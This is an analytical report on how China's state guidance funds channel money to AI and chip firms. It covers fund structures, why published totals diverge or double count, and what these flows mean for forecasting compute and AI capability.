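# Where China's State AI Investment Funds Go, and What That Means for Compute Governance

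## How state money reaches AI firms, and what compute governance is

A government guidance fund is an investment fund that a central or local government in China sets up to put public and outside money into industries it favours, such as artificial intelligence, semiconductors, electric cars and biotechnology. Unlike a subsidy, an investment from a guidance fund buys a stake in a company, which the state can in principle sell later to recover its money. *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, by Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, lists the main central funds. The National AI Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), which two ministries set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) in committed capital, meaning money that its investors have promised. The third phase of the central chip fund, known as the Big Fund, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion).

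People often use figures like these to gauge how strong China's AI will become, reasoning that money buys chips and chips are used to build models. Following that reasoning requires some background on how Chinese public money reaches companies and why people who want to govern AI focus so much on chips.

### What a guidance fund is

In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council (2025), which runs the business of China's cabinet, issued guidelines for state investment funds. It defined them as funds that governments at any level establish "through budgetary arrangements", alone or with outside investors, and that use "market-oriented methods such as equity investment". The State Council approves any fund with central government money in it. Provinces and prefectures approve their own funds, while counties needed approval from the level above. Since June 2026, in principle, counties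 and districts may not set up new funds, as the rating agency Dagong noted in *从扩规模到提质量* (2026).

Most guidance funds are limited partnerships, the legal form that venture capital funds use worldwide. The limited partners supply the money, and the general partner chooses the investments and runs the fund. The Fudan University economist Lan Xiaohuan gives an example in *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*. A limited partner puts 1 million yuan (about $140,000) into a two-year fund. The general partner takes a fee of 2% a year, or 40,000 yuan in all, whether the fund gains or loses. If the fund loses 500,000 yuan, the limited partner gets 460,000 back. If it gains 500,000, the limited partner first receives its principal and an agreed return of 8% a year, or 160,000 yuan. After the fee, 300,000 yuan of profit remains. The general partner keeps a fifth of that, and the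 limited partner receives 1.4 million yuan in total.

Guidance funds also use this structure, with a government sponsor that usually means to put in 20 to 30% of the money and raise the rest from what Chinese documents call "social capital" (社会资本), according to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021). The term covers any money from outside the government budget, including money from state-owned companies and state-run banks, though many commentators take it to mean private money. A fund can therefore report that each yuan of public money drew in three yuan of social capital even if it has no private investors. Sponsors do try to attract private investors, sometimes by paying them first. In the arrangement that Kwan describes in *China’s VC/PE Market Transformed by the Rise of State-owned Capital*, private limited partners get back their principal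 and an agreed return before the state partners receive anything.

The general partner may be a government-owned company or a private firm of professional investors. Its freedom to choose investments varies. Fujian province's finance department, in *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), tells government departments to stay out of investment decisions as a general rule and not to name projects. But Luong and colleagues found that officials and government-appointed review committees influence individual deals to varying degrees. In KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*, an investment banker told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that many state-backed deals need sign-off at a "secretary-level meeting".

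### One yuan, from budget to company

The public money in a state investment fund comes from taxes, land sales or the profits of state-owned companies. The Fujian rules allow all three sources by letting a fund draw on the general budget, the budget for government-managed funds and the budget for state capital. The finance department pays the money into the fund or gives it to a state-owned company that holds the stake on the government's behalf.

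State money often goes first to a fund of funds, whose manager chooses other managers and commits money to the sub-funds they run. Each sub-fund raises more from its own limited partners and then buys shares in companies. Under the 2025 guidelines, sub-funds should in principle invest directly in projects, to prevent funds from nesting inside funds. The central government's National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, launched in 2025 with an announced 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), still has three tiers: a national company, three regional funds, and a layer of sub-funds that private venture firms typically run. Kwan points out that the regional funds officially count as sub-funds but behave like funds of funds, since they invest in other funds as well as in companies.

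Limited partners commit a sum and pay it in as the fund calls for it, so a fund's committed capital, paid-in capital and invested capital can be quite different on any given date. The fund's target size, which is the amount its managers hope to raise, is usually larger than all three. Adding a fund of funds to its own sub-funds counts the same yuan twice.

The government of Haidian, the Beijing district that is home to Peking and Tsinghua universities, invests in AI firms through a growth fund belonging to Zhongguancun Science City, the district's technology investment arm. According to KrASIA, the only limited partner in the fund's third phase is the Haidian State-owned Asset Investment Group, which the district government owns. That phase launched in February 2025 with a total size of 10 billion yuan ($1.4 billion), of which the district committed 9.9 billion. The first two phases had already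 invested more than 10 billion yuan in companies and in funds run by outside managers. The direct holdings include the model developer Zhipu AI and the chip designers Moore Threads and Kunlunxin.

This structure does not oblige a company to spend the money on chips. In October 2026 the AI company 01.AI signed a deal with investors backed by the city of Hangzhou and its Linping district for hundreds of millions of yuan (tens of millions of dollars, or a little over $100 million at most), according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In exchange, 01.AI will move its headquarters to Linping and build a base there for helping businesses adopt AI. The company used to train its own large models, but now it adapts other developers' models, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, for business customers. In September it stopped offering access to models through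 its public platform. The deal belongs in a tally of state investment in AI, but it is very weak evidence about frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

### The other channels

Chinese governments support AI companies in several other ways, and a headline figure for "state AI spending" may mix any of them together.

| Channel | What the company gets | How it differs from a guidance fund's stake |
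|---|---|---|
| Grants | Cash for a project, or vouchers towards rented computing | The state gets no shares and no repayment |
| Tax breaks | A smaller tax bill | No money changes hands, and a company with no profits may gain little |
| State bank loans | Borrowed money | The company owes principal and interest even if it fails |
| Local government bonds | Mostly infrastructure, such as buildings and power lines | Bondholders supply the money and the local government carries the debt |
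| Procurement | Orders for its products | The company has to deliver something |
| Cheap power | A lower electricity price | Only whoever runs the machines benefits |
| Spending by state-owned telecom operators | Computing to rent, or orders for chips and servers | The operator pays from its own investment budget and keeps the machines |

These channels overlap. China Mobile, a state-owned telecom operator that builds data centres out of its own budget, is also a major investor in the Big Fund and runs several venture funds. Kwan describes another kind of state investor, the government investment platform, which may raise money through bonds and bank loans to buy shares. Hefei's platform did well-known deals of this kind with the screen maker BOE and the electric car company NIO. Guidance funds are more restricted. *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), from the National Development and Reform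 Commission, China's planning ministry, forbids them to guarantee a company's debts, trade futures or disguise a loan as a shareholding to hide local government debt.

Older forms of state support have become more restricted. Since August 2024, a regulation has barred local governments from giving chosen companies tax preferences or selective subsidies unless a law authorises it. Buying shares is now one of the easier ways left for a city to favour a particular company.

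### How the state came to dominate Chinese venture capital

Foreign capital's share of the money raised for venture capital and private equity in China fell from 91% in 2006 to 2% in 2025, according to figures Kwan takes from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO.

The legal groundwork for guidance funds dates from 2005 to 2008, when Beijing allowed governments to set up venture funds, wrote the limited partnership into law and approved the fund-of-funds model. Little happened for several years until, in Lan's account, the new Budget Law of 2014 set off a boom. The law restricted the subsidies and tax rebates that local governments had been giving companies out of their annual budgets. It also meant that money a local government left unspent for two years might go to the treasury of the government above it. Funds gave officials somewhere to put the money. Capital under the funds' management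 grew from roughly 40 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) in 2013 to more than 1 trillion yuan ($150 billion) in 2016. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from a Stanford centre on the Chinese economy. Since 2019 the pace has dropped to 115 a year, which the brief attributes to slower growth and stricter rules.

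Other investors then began to leave, a change Wang dates to 2018, when new asset management rules cut off the largest source of private money inside China. Beijing's campaign against its internet companies followed in 2021. An American law also threatened to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges, where investors had usually cashed out. In August 2023 President Biden ordered limits on American investment in Chinese AI, and many international firms pulled back well before the order took effect in January 2025. Deals that included a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023.

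By Wang's figures, state-owned capital supplied 82% of all new limited-partner contributions by 2024. A survey of these investors by the data firm Zerone, with China Merchants Bank and the news agency Cailianshe, *中国私募股权市场出资人解读报告2025* (2025), found that the state supplied 88.8% of what institutions committed in 2024, according to the trade news site Laoyaoba. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that Zerone's figure rose from just under 79% in 2021 to above 90% in 2025. A partner at the advisory firm Lighthouse Capital told 36Kr that state-backed and government-affiliated investors supplied 41% of the money in yuan funds in 2023. Much of the variation is probably due to different definitions of state capital. The 88.8% figure includes money from all state-controlled institutions as well as the government's own money.

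According to the Zerone survey, institutions committed 1.27 trillion yuan ($176 billion) in 2024, about six-tenths of the 2020 figure, so the state's share grew partly because other investors were leaving. State investors committed roughly 1.13 trillion yuan ($157 billion), of which guidance funds accounted for 229.9 billion ($32 billion), about a fifth. Most of the state's venture money comes from state companies, platforms and banks, so a list of guidance funds would miss it.

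State-owned general partners also dominate fund management, running about 70% of the money under management at the end of 2025. Yue (2026) reported in *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China’s Venture Ecosystem* that no new private equity or venture capital manager registered with the industry association in June 2026, the first such month in the system's twelve years. Jin Yuhang, who founded a venture firm in Sichuan with mostly private backers, said in Caixin Global's *In Depth* (2025) that state capital now stands behind 90% of his limited partners and that he feels like "the Minister of Investment Promotion". Some foreign firms are returning by partnering with local government funds, according to Yicai Global's *VC Firms, Local Government Funds Ally to Back Chinese Tech Startups*.

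### Compute governance

Compute is the processing capacity available for training and running AI models. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, which are chips built for this work. Nvidia's are the best known, and Huawei's Ascend line is the leading Chinese alternative. Compute governance means steering or monitoring AI development through these chips and the data centres that house them. American export controls on advanced chips are the most prominent example.

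The standard early statement of the idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues published in February 2024. Anyone building an AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy at almost no cost and cannot take back once it is out. Compute is hardware, and the paper picks out four properties that make it easier to get hold of:

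- It is detectable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of accelerators in buildings that draw a great deal of electricity.
- It is excludable, since a seller can refuse to supply a chip.
- It is quantifiable: one can count chips and look up how fast each one runs.
- Very few companies make it. Nvidia designs most of the leading accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the process depends on.

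A government could use these properties to see who can train large models, to direct compute towards some users and away from others, or to enforce rules. Sastry and colleagues warned of risks, including threats to privacy and the concentration of power in whoever controls the chips. They also warned that better algorithms would let developers do more with less hardware.

Computing capacity has been hard to count in practice. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), collected public information on 500 large AI computing clusters worldwide and estimated that their data covered only 10 to 20% of total capacity. When nobody publishes a chip count, it is tempting to use an announced budget instead.

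A fund's announced budget may be a poor predictor of how much usable compute reaches a capable developer. Wang argues that American limits on investment in Chinese AI will change little in the end, because they act on the supply of funding and funding "is not the binding constraint". If she is right, another hundred billion yuan in announced funding need not bring much more computing power. For a large budget to lead to usable compute, the fund has to raise the money it announces and then invest it. The investment has to pay for accelerators, when it could as easily go into robots or an office in Linping. Whoever runs the accelerators has to get them working, keep them busy, and know how to train a frontier model.

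## Fund totals: what was announced, promised and paid in

Published totals for Chinese state investment funds range from about 3 trillion yuan to almost 17 trillion, depending on who is counting and what they include. Most come from three Chinese organisations. Zero2IPO and CVSource are data firms that track venture capital, while the FOF Research Centre (母基金研究中心) covers only funds of funds. Here are their main counts in date order, in trillions of yuan.

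| Date | Data from | What it covers | Funds | Target size | Other measure of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | Zero2IPO | Guidance funds | 1,741 | 11 | 4.76 raised |
| End of 2021 | Zero2IPO | Guidance funds | 1,849 | 10.18 | – |
| Mid-2024 | FOF Research Centre | Guidance funds that are funds of funds | 318 | 5.67 | 4.52 under management |
| End of 2024 | Zero2IPO | Guidance funds, without infrastructure partnerships | 2,023 | 10.39 | 6.44 committed |
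| End of 2024 | CVSource | Government investment funds | 1,627 | – | 3.35 |
| Mid-2026 | FOF Research Centre | Guidance funds that are funds of funds | 346 | – | 3.05 under management |
| September 2026 | CVSource | Other funds that state investors run or dominate | 16,205 | – | 16.8 |

### Targets and promises

By Zero2IPO's 2020 count, which Luong and colleagues cite in their study, the funds had raised 4.76 trillion yuan ($672 billion), about 43% of the 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) in targets set out in their registration documents. Outside investors were reluctant to contribute, and so were some of the governments that had announced the funds. In 2018 a fund manager told a state-run newspaper that their company had signed a contract to run a 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) fund, but that the deal fell through because the government could not afford it.

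Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, used the same database to count how many funds had reached their fundraising targets, and interviewed five people in Beijing who knew the business. Of the 1,849 funds in existence by the end of 2021, 480 (26%) had reached their target and another 61% were still raising money. This measure treats a fund at 95% of its target the same as one that has raised nothing, so the 26% is not comparable with the 43%. It does show that the shortfall was spread across many funds and not confined to a few giant ones.

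The shortfall was worse in the west and north-east than in the east and centre, and may have been worst in the north-east, home to much of China's declining heavy industry. A private equity executive told Wei and colleagues that governments in rich coastal provinces such as Zhejiang and Jiangsu could secure as much as 70% of a fund's target themselves. Some northern governments put in 10% at most and left the fund's managers to raise the rest.

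Wei and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. A local government typically tells venture firms where or in what to invest, and expects them to raise two or three yuan of private money for each yuan of its own. The best firms dislike these terms and can raise money elsewhere. Weaker firms accept them but have trouble finding the private money. From 2018, new financial rules stopped banks from supplying easy credit. Officials advertised large targets but then held back, because they could be accused of losing state assets if an investment failed.

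Turnover among local leaders made this worse. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, capital of the poor province of Guizhou, set up a big data fund with an insurance industry fund as its partner. According to Wei and colleagues, the partner contributed 20 to 30 billion yuan (about $3 to 4.5 billion) in the first two years. The city expected to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan in investment. The governor behind the province's data strategy left in July 2017. As of 2021 the database had no record of any investment by the fund, though Guizhou did get data centres from Apple, Tencent and Huawei by other means. A new leader gains little from a predecessor's fund and usually prefers to announce another one, and the national total then includes both.

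Nationwide, 633 of the 1,849 funds, or 34%, had made at least one recorded investment. The true share is probably higher, because Zero2IPO relies on public records and misses undisclosed deals. Even so, many funds had little more than a target size.

The figures looked better by the end of 2024, when Zero2IPO's widest total was 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.05 trillion) in committed capital. Excluding partnerships that finance infrastructure, the total was 6.44 trillion yuan ($880 billion), about 62% of the 10.39 trillion yuan ($1.42 trillion) target. In *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026), the rating agency Lianhe gives the same 6.44 trillion yuan figure for 2,023 industrial and venture funds.

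The funds' money as a share of their target rose from 43% in 2020 to 62% in 2024, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 2024 ratio leaves out infrastructure partnerships, and it counts money committed, which may be a looser standard than the money "raised" counted in 2020. The target total also fell between the two dates, even though the number of funds rose, and a lower target raises the ratio by itself. Some of the improvement may still be real, as Wei and colleagues found that completion rates recovered after 2018 and that governments closed dead funds.

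### Promises and cash

Even 62% overstates the cash received, because investors pay their commitments in instalments. Suppose a city announces a fund with a target of 10 billion yuan, and investors commit 6.2 billion. If the manager has called for 30% of that so far, the fund has received 1.86 billion yuan, but it still counts as 62% full by the measure above. The other 4.34 billion may come over several years, or some of it may never come because an investor runs out of money.

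By 2024 that was a common worry. In *打破耐心资本“梗阻”* (2024), the China Securities Journal reporter Yang Wanyu quoted someone in the fund-of-funds business who said that state funds were finding it increasingly hard to turn promised money into cash for projects. Yang noted that the size a local government announces is usually only a target. In the FOF Research Centre's data for June 2024, guidance funds had a planned size of 5.67 trillion yuan ($780 billion) and an actual size of 4.52 trillion ($620 billion), or 80% of the plan. That is the highest ratio in any of these counts, but the data cover only 318 funds of funds, and it is unclear whether "actual" size means money paid in.

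Local governments have less money to pay in than when they made many of these promises. Their income from selling land fell from 8.71 trillion yuan ($1.35 trillion) in 2021 to 4.15 trillion ($580 billion) in 2025, according to the brokerage China Securities in *从“土地财政”到“股权财政”* (2026). It fell by more than another quarter in the first eight months of 2026.

The planning ministry has started to grade funds on their paid-in capital. As Lianhe explains, a fund's score for backing new industries under the January 2026 rules depends on the share of its paid-in capital that it invests in them. A fund gets full marks for attracting outside money only if outsiders have supplied at least half of its paid-in capital. Announcing a bigger target doesn't improve either score. If the ministry published the underlying figures, they would be far more useful to a forecaster than anything in the table.

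### Why the totals disagree, and why they are now falling

*政府投资基金* (Lin and Tang, 2026), a survey of the field by two economists at Beijing Normal University, gives two very different sizes for the sector at the end of 2024. The text reports more than 2,000 funds with over 8 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments, while a chart based on CVSource data shows 1,627 funds with about 3.35 trillion yuan ($460 billion). These figures could both be right, because one data firm may include sub-funds and outside money that another leaves out, or funds that never got beyond an announcement.

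Commentators also mix figures from different sources. *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* (Yang, 2025) cites Zero2IPO's target total of 12.19 trillion yuan ($1.7 trillion) for the end of 2023. It also quotes a member of China's political advisory body who said that more than 2,000 funds managed about 4.5 trillion yuan in June 2024. Dividing the second total by the first gives 37%, which would suggest that the funds held a smaller share of their target than in 2020. But the FOF Research Centre reported almost exactly the same 4.5 trillion yuan for just 318 funds that month. Quite possibly, someone had combined one organisation's total with another's fund count.

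Data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. Zero2IPO's database, which Lin and Tang used for their analysis, listed just over 1,900 government funds with a business registration at the end of 2025. The latest count that includes an amount of money is for 30 June 2026, when the FOF Research Centre counted 346 guidance funds managing 3.05 trillion yuan (about $440 billion), according to National Business Daily's *中国母基金“半年报”出炉* (2026). Two years earlier, the centre counted 318 funds managing 4.52 trillion yuan, so unless it changed its method, the money under management fell by about a third while the number of funds grew.

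Much of that fall could come from merging funds and cancelling unused commitments. In its June 2026 rules, the State Council also told provinces to merge overlapping funds, as Dagong notes. Wei and colleagues note that Shenzhen had already closed 19 inactive sub-funds in 2021 and taken back 5.72 billion yuan ($890 million) in commitments. Cancelling commitments that would never have been paid lowers the total without reducing the money companies receive. Tang Jincao, who founded the research centre, told National Business Daily that people used to judge funds by their size and now look at how much of the money has arrived.

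Investment has also fallen. Funds of funds of all kinds invested 370.5 billion yuan ($53 billion) in the first half of 2023 and 294 billion ($41 billion) in the first half of 2024. Investment partly recovered to 333.8 billion ($46 billion) in 2025, then fell to 260.9 billion ($38 billion) in the first half of 2026. In the first half of 2024 the funds' total size grew by 6.5% while they invested 20.6% less than a year before, so the total alone does not show whether investment is rising or falling.

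The largest figure in the table, 16.8 trillion yuan (about $2.4 trillion), is CVSource's total for 16,205 "state-capital funds", according to National Business Daily's *基金更小，投向更硬* (2026). These are private equity funds that a state-owned institution manages or state investors dominate. The definition excludes government investment funds, so the total doesn't measure the size of China's guidance funds. State investors set up 22.4% more state-capital funds in the first three quarters of 2026 than a year earlier, but with 14.2% less money in total, so the average new fund was smaller. Some institutions now choose a project first and then create a fund to pay for it. The announced size of such a fund should be close to what the company receives.

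### Counting the same yuan twice

Of the national AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), 60 billion comes from the third phase of the Big Fund, the state chip fund. Adding the two funds' totals gives 404 billion yuan, but that counts the 60 billion twice. The investors behind them have promised only about 344 billion, and the AI fund added at most 60 million yuan ($8 million) of new money.

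The launch still showed that the central government wanted about a sixth of its newest chip fund to go to AI. Because this allocated part of the chip fund rather than adding to it, a forecaster who counts it as $8 billion of extra money for Chinese AI overstates the total by the full $8 billion.

The Big Fund also invests in local funds. Wei and colleagues cite its stake in the Shanghai Integrated Circuit Industry Fund, and a tally that includes both funds would count that stake twice. State investors also hold stakes in the Big Fund itself. Beijing E-Town, a local state investment company, and China Mobile each held 7.21% of its first phase. A list of what each state investor has put into technology would count those stakes once under the investor and again under the fund.

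CVSource's 16.8 trillion yuan probably overlaps with the FOF Research Centre's 3.05 trillion in this way. CVSource leaves out the guidance funds, but its definition seems to cover sub-funds that guidance funds invest in and state companies manage. To avoid double counting, the money can be counted either at the top, where governments and other investors put it in, or at the bottom, where companies receive it.

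### How 100 billion became a trillion

On 26 December 2025 the central government launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. The state is providing 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion), and officials hope the fund, its regional funds and their sub-funds will reach 1 trillion yuan (about $143 billion) once other investors have joined. *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025), published by Caixin that day, uses the state's contribution in its headline, while *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, from another Chinese business outlet, uses the target.

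The 100 billion yuan is about as secure as an announced sum can be, because it comes from ultra-long special treasury bonds, according to Huanqiu (环球网), and so doesn't depend on a city selling land. The 1 trillion yuan is a projection, but readers could easily mistake it for a budget. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) reported that by February 2026 a senior science ministry official was describing the fund by that figure, as its "estimated total scale".

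The fund has a life of 20 years. Its three regional funds cover the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, and reports of their size conflict. China Daily (2025) wrote on 27 December that the three should exceed 50 billion yuan ($7.1 billion) in total. Two days later, the same outlet's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put each fund at more than 50 billion yuan. The second figure is more plausible, because three funds totalling 50 billion yuan could not hold 100 billion yuan of state money.

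If the regional funds hold about 150 billion yuan, the sub-funds have to raise the rest of the trillion yuan. Officials expect more than 600 sub-funds, according to gov.cn, the central government's website. To total a trillion yuan, 600 sub-funds would need an average of about 1.7 billion yuan ($240 million) each. The average state-capital fund set up in the first nine months of 2026 had 650 million yuan.

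The regional funds would also have to supply only a small share of the sub-funds' money. Lin and Tang say a government fund of funds can usually supply at most 20 to 30% of a sub-fund. At those shares, 150 billion yuan supports between 500 and 750 billion yuan of sub-funds. To reach a trillion, the regional funds could supply only 15%, and outside investors would have to put in almost six yuan for each yuan from a regional fund. Any money the regional funds invest directly in companies would make a trillion harder to reach.

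Past fundraising gives little reason to expect that. Local governments sought two or three yuan of private money for each public yuan, but Wei and colleagues found that they often could not get it. In 2016, national auditors examined 235 government funds in 16 provinces and reported a figure of 15% for outside money. Luong and colleagues interpret this as the share of funds that had raised any outside money, while Wei and colleagues interpret it as the private share of the funds' capital. Under either interpretation, the funds raised far less private money per public yuan than the trillion requires.

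For comparison, the central government set up an earlier national fund with a similar name, the National Emerging Industry Venture Capital Guidance Fund, in 2015 with a target of 40 billion yuan ($6.4 billion). According to Wei and colleagues, one of its main sub-funds raised about 18 billion yuan ($2.7 billion) at its founding in 2017 and put 4.5 billion yuan into sub-funds of its own.

Some funds beat their targets. The Big Fund's first phase aimed for 120 billion yuan and raised 138.7 billion ($21.3 billion). Its investors included the finance ministry, a state development bank's investment arm, China Tobacco and China Mobile. One Chinese commentator quoted by Luong and colleagues found no private capital in it. The new venture fund could perhaps reach a trillion in the same way, if the state told enough of its companies and banks to join. Much of the "outside" money would then be state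 money already counted in another total.

Provinces also announce totals much larger than the sums invested. Sichuan opened a fund of funds in August 2024 with 20 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) in registered capital. Two years later it had 76 funds with a combined target above 120 billion yuan ($17 billion), according to *从200亿到1200亿* (2026), Shi and Peng's report for a provincial news site. The report presents this as public money growing more than sixfold. Twelve of the 76 funds exist partly to finance the other 64, so the 120 billion may well count some money twice. The province also takes credit for more than 300 billion yuan ($43 billion) of social capital. That is over twice the funds' combined target, so it presumably includes what other investors spent on the same projects. Actual investment came to a little over 35 billion yuan ($5 billion), less than a third of the combined target.

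### What a fund's size measures

Lin and Tang compared provinces by the target size of their funds relative to the local economy. Rich provinces with sound finances and plenty of promising companies ranked low, while provinces with weaker industry and tighter budgets ranked highest. Lin and Tang also counted the official documents about attracting investment that each province issued between 2010 and 2024, and found that provinces with more of these documents for their size tended to have bigger funds.

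This is good evidence that a fund's announced size reflects how badly a government wants industry more than how much it can spend. Together with Wei and colleagues' regional figures, it suggests that some of the most ambitious targets are in the places least able to meet them. The totals are still a useful sign of intent, because a province that announces an AI fund has told its officials, banks and state companies what to favour, and some of them will act on it whether or not the fund raises the full amount.

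A fund's total is also a poor basis for forecasting AI capability because what matters is how much money reaches developers in a particular year. The national venture fund's 100 billion yuan would come to 5 billion yuan ($700 million) a year if spread evenly over 20 years. Actual spending will be uneven and probably weighted towards the early years, but nobody can work out the schedule from the total. Newer funds make this harder, such as the one Guangdong launched in May 2026 with no end date.

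A fund's total also includes no fixed share for AI. Almost every province's largest fund lists some combination of advanced machinery, electric cars, new materials, biomedicine and big data among its priorities, and AI companies compete with all of these for money. The national venture fund's remit covers biotechnology as well as semiconductors. To estimate how much went to AI, one has to examine the funds' investments company by company.

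## Tracing investments from funds to firms

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), four economists at MIT, Harvard and Oxford, have made the most thorough attempt to trace Chinese government investments from funds to firms. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, they followed money from 1,863 government funds to 45,419 companies. They classed 9,623 of these as AI firms, which received about 1.2 trillion yuan ($184 billion) between 2000 and mid-2023.

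Other researchers now use that figure to compare countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites it in warning that private investment figures, which put US investment at 23 times China's in 2025, leave out government money. The figure's reliability depends on how Beraja and colleagues traced the money and what they counted as an AI firm.

### Four layers of shareholders

Government funds made 82% of their investments, accounting for 73% of the money, through other funds rather than directly in companies. A list of their direct investments would therefore consist mainly of fund names and show little about the companies that ultimately receive the money.

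To trace investments from funds to firms, Beraja and colleagues took the names of government funds from Zero2IPO and CVSource and looked them up in Tianyancha, a commercial database of China's company registrations that lists the current and past shareholders of about 80 million firms. If a government fund held shares in an operating company, meaning one that made a product or sold a service, they stopped there. If it held a stake in another fund, they looked up what that fund owned, and repeated the step up to four times. They traced the money through 6,514 intermediate funds and linked more than 90% of it to an operating company.

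Suppose a city's guidance fund invests in a provincial fund of funds, which invests in a venture fund, which buys shares in a robot maker. Of these, the city fund directly holds only the fund of funds. The venture fund is in the second layer of its holdings and the robot maker is in the third.

Determining how much of the robot maker's money came from the city is harder. If the city supplied a fifth of the venture fund's capital, it should get credit for a fifth of the investment. The paper's written method gives no rule for this split, so the total may include some of the outside investors' money.

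The overall figure of $912 billion, or roughly 6 trillion yuan, is similarly uncertain. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as the amount the funds invested in the decade to mid-2023, and in another as the funds' total capital. If it is capital, some of it may not have reached any company by then. They also put AI's share of the funds' investment at 23%, although $184 billion is only 20% of $912 billion. The 23% may be a share of the money they traced.

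### What counts as an AI firm

Every company in China registers a description of its business. Beraja and colleagues searched these descriptions for 13 terms, including "machine learning" and "facial recognition" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". They counted every company that mentioned at least one term as an AI firm, which gave them about 1.4 million firms. This definition is broad enough that it could include a factory that installs conveyor belts or a marketing agency that offers big-data analysis.

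Official counts are much smaller. *China Home to Over 6,000 AI Firms in 2025* (2026), from the People's Government of Hunan Province, reports that the industry ministry counted just over 6,000 AI enterprises in 2025. A state research institute had counted just over 5,300 that September, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025). So by 2023 government funds had backed more "AI firms" than the ministry counted in the whole country two years later. Some had presumably closed by then, but most of the gap probably comes from how "AI firm" is defined. Wang cites a figure of roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that dissolved or deregistered in the past two years, which also makes sense only under a very loose definition.

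Government funds invested in 9,623 AI-related firms, about one in 145 of the 1.4 million companies that matched the keywords. SCCEI's research brief mistakenly said that 23% of the funds' investment had gone to 1.4 million AI-related firms. That would average less than 1 million yuan per firm, which would make the policy look like a small grant scheme. The firms that received investment got an average of around 130 million yuan ($19 million) each.

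Because the definition is so loose, 1.2 trillion yuan is best treated as an upper bound on what these funds had put into AI by mid-2023. It includes companies for which AI is a sideline, and it counts the whole investment in a company even if only part of the money paid for AI work. Chips are an exception, because none of the 13 keywords refers to semiconductors. A chipmaker would be missing unless its registration also mentioned something like AI or automation. Total state support could also be higher than this figure, since state companies and investment platforms buy shares without going through a guidance fund.

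Narrower definitions give much smaller totals. *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026) uses deal records from the data firm PitchBook, where Tng and George work. Its annual figures for venture investment in Chinese AI, which include investors of every kind, add up to about $105 billion for 2016 to 2023.

| Count | Whose money | What counts as AI | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
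| Beraja and colleagues | Government funds | Any of 13 keywords in a company's registration | 2000 to mid-2023 | 1.2 trillion yuan ($184 billion) |
| Tng and George | All venture investors | PitchBook's own classification | 2016–2023 | About 700 billion yuan ($105 billion) |
| Stanford HAI | Private investors | AI companies that have raised over $1.5 million | 2013–2025 | About 900 billion yuan ($132 billion) |

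The $184 billion figure for government funds' AI investments is hard to reconcile with the $105 billion that all venture investors together put in over the years when most of the money flowed. Some of the gap must come from deals that PitchBook missed, but a good part surely comes from the conveyor belts. The first and last rows can't be added to get a total for China because they use different definitions of AI.

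For 2025 alone, the narrower counts are fairly close. Tng and George count $10.5 billion, Stanford HAI $12.4 billion and the OECD $13.9 billion. All three fall between 75 and 100 billion yuan.

These figures are of little use for forecasting frontier models. Beraja and colleagues' data end in mid-2023, and three of the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and StepFun, were only founded that year. The founding dates come from WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of five independent frontier developers by a company that sells ownership data. The other two, MiniMax and Zhipu, were founded in 2021 and 2019. Nearly all of the 1.2 trillion yuan must have gone to companies that weren't developing frontier models, and an average of 130 million yuan per firm would not have paid for much frontier training anyway.

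### Which firms the funds chose

AI made up 23% of the money that government funds invested and 21% of what private funds invested. The two kinds of fund also shared four of their top five industries, including software and the manufacture of computers, chips and electronics. Although officials call AI a strategic priority, government funds favoured it only slightly more than private funds did, at least up to 2023. Almost every government fund held some AI firms, but only a few specialised in them.

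Government and private funds differ much more in where they invest. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces. Government funds are spread more evenly, and poorer provinces have a larger share of the country's government fund money than of its AI firms. Beraja and colleagues think this may help promising founders who can't easily move to Beijing or Shanghai, where the private investors are. The spread may also result from rules that require many local funds to invest locally, whether or not the best companies are there.

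Government funds also picked firms with fewer software products on record. Beraja and colleagues counted each firm's products and compared the firms with similar ones that had received no venture capital. The second and third rows also adjust for a firm's age and its earlier software output.

| Compared with AI firms that had no venture capital | Backed by government funds | Backed by private funds |
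|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
| Software products by 2023 | 6.3 more | 14.4 more |
| Growth in software products | 507 percentage points higher | 380 percentage points higher |

The firms the government chose grew faster in percentage terms, but the firms private funds chose still added more than twice as much software because they started from a larger base. For example, a firm that starts with one product and grows by 500% ends up with six, while a firm that starts with three and grows by 380% ends up with about 14.

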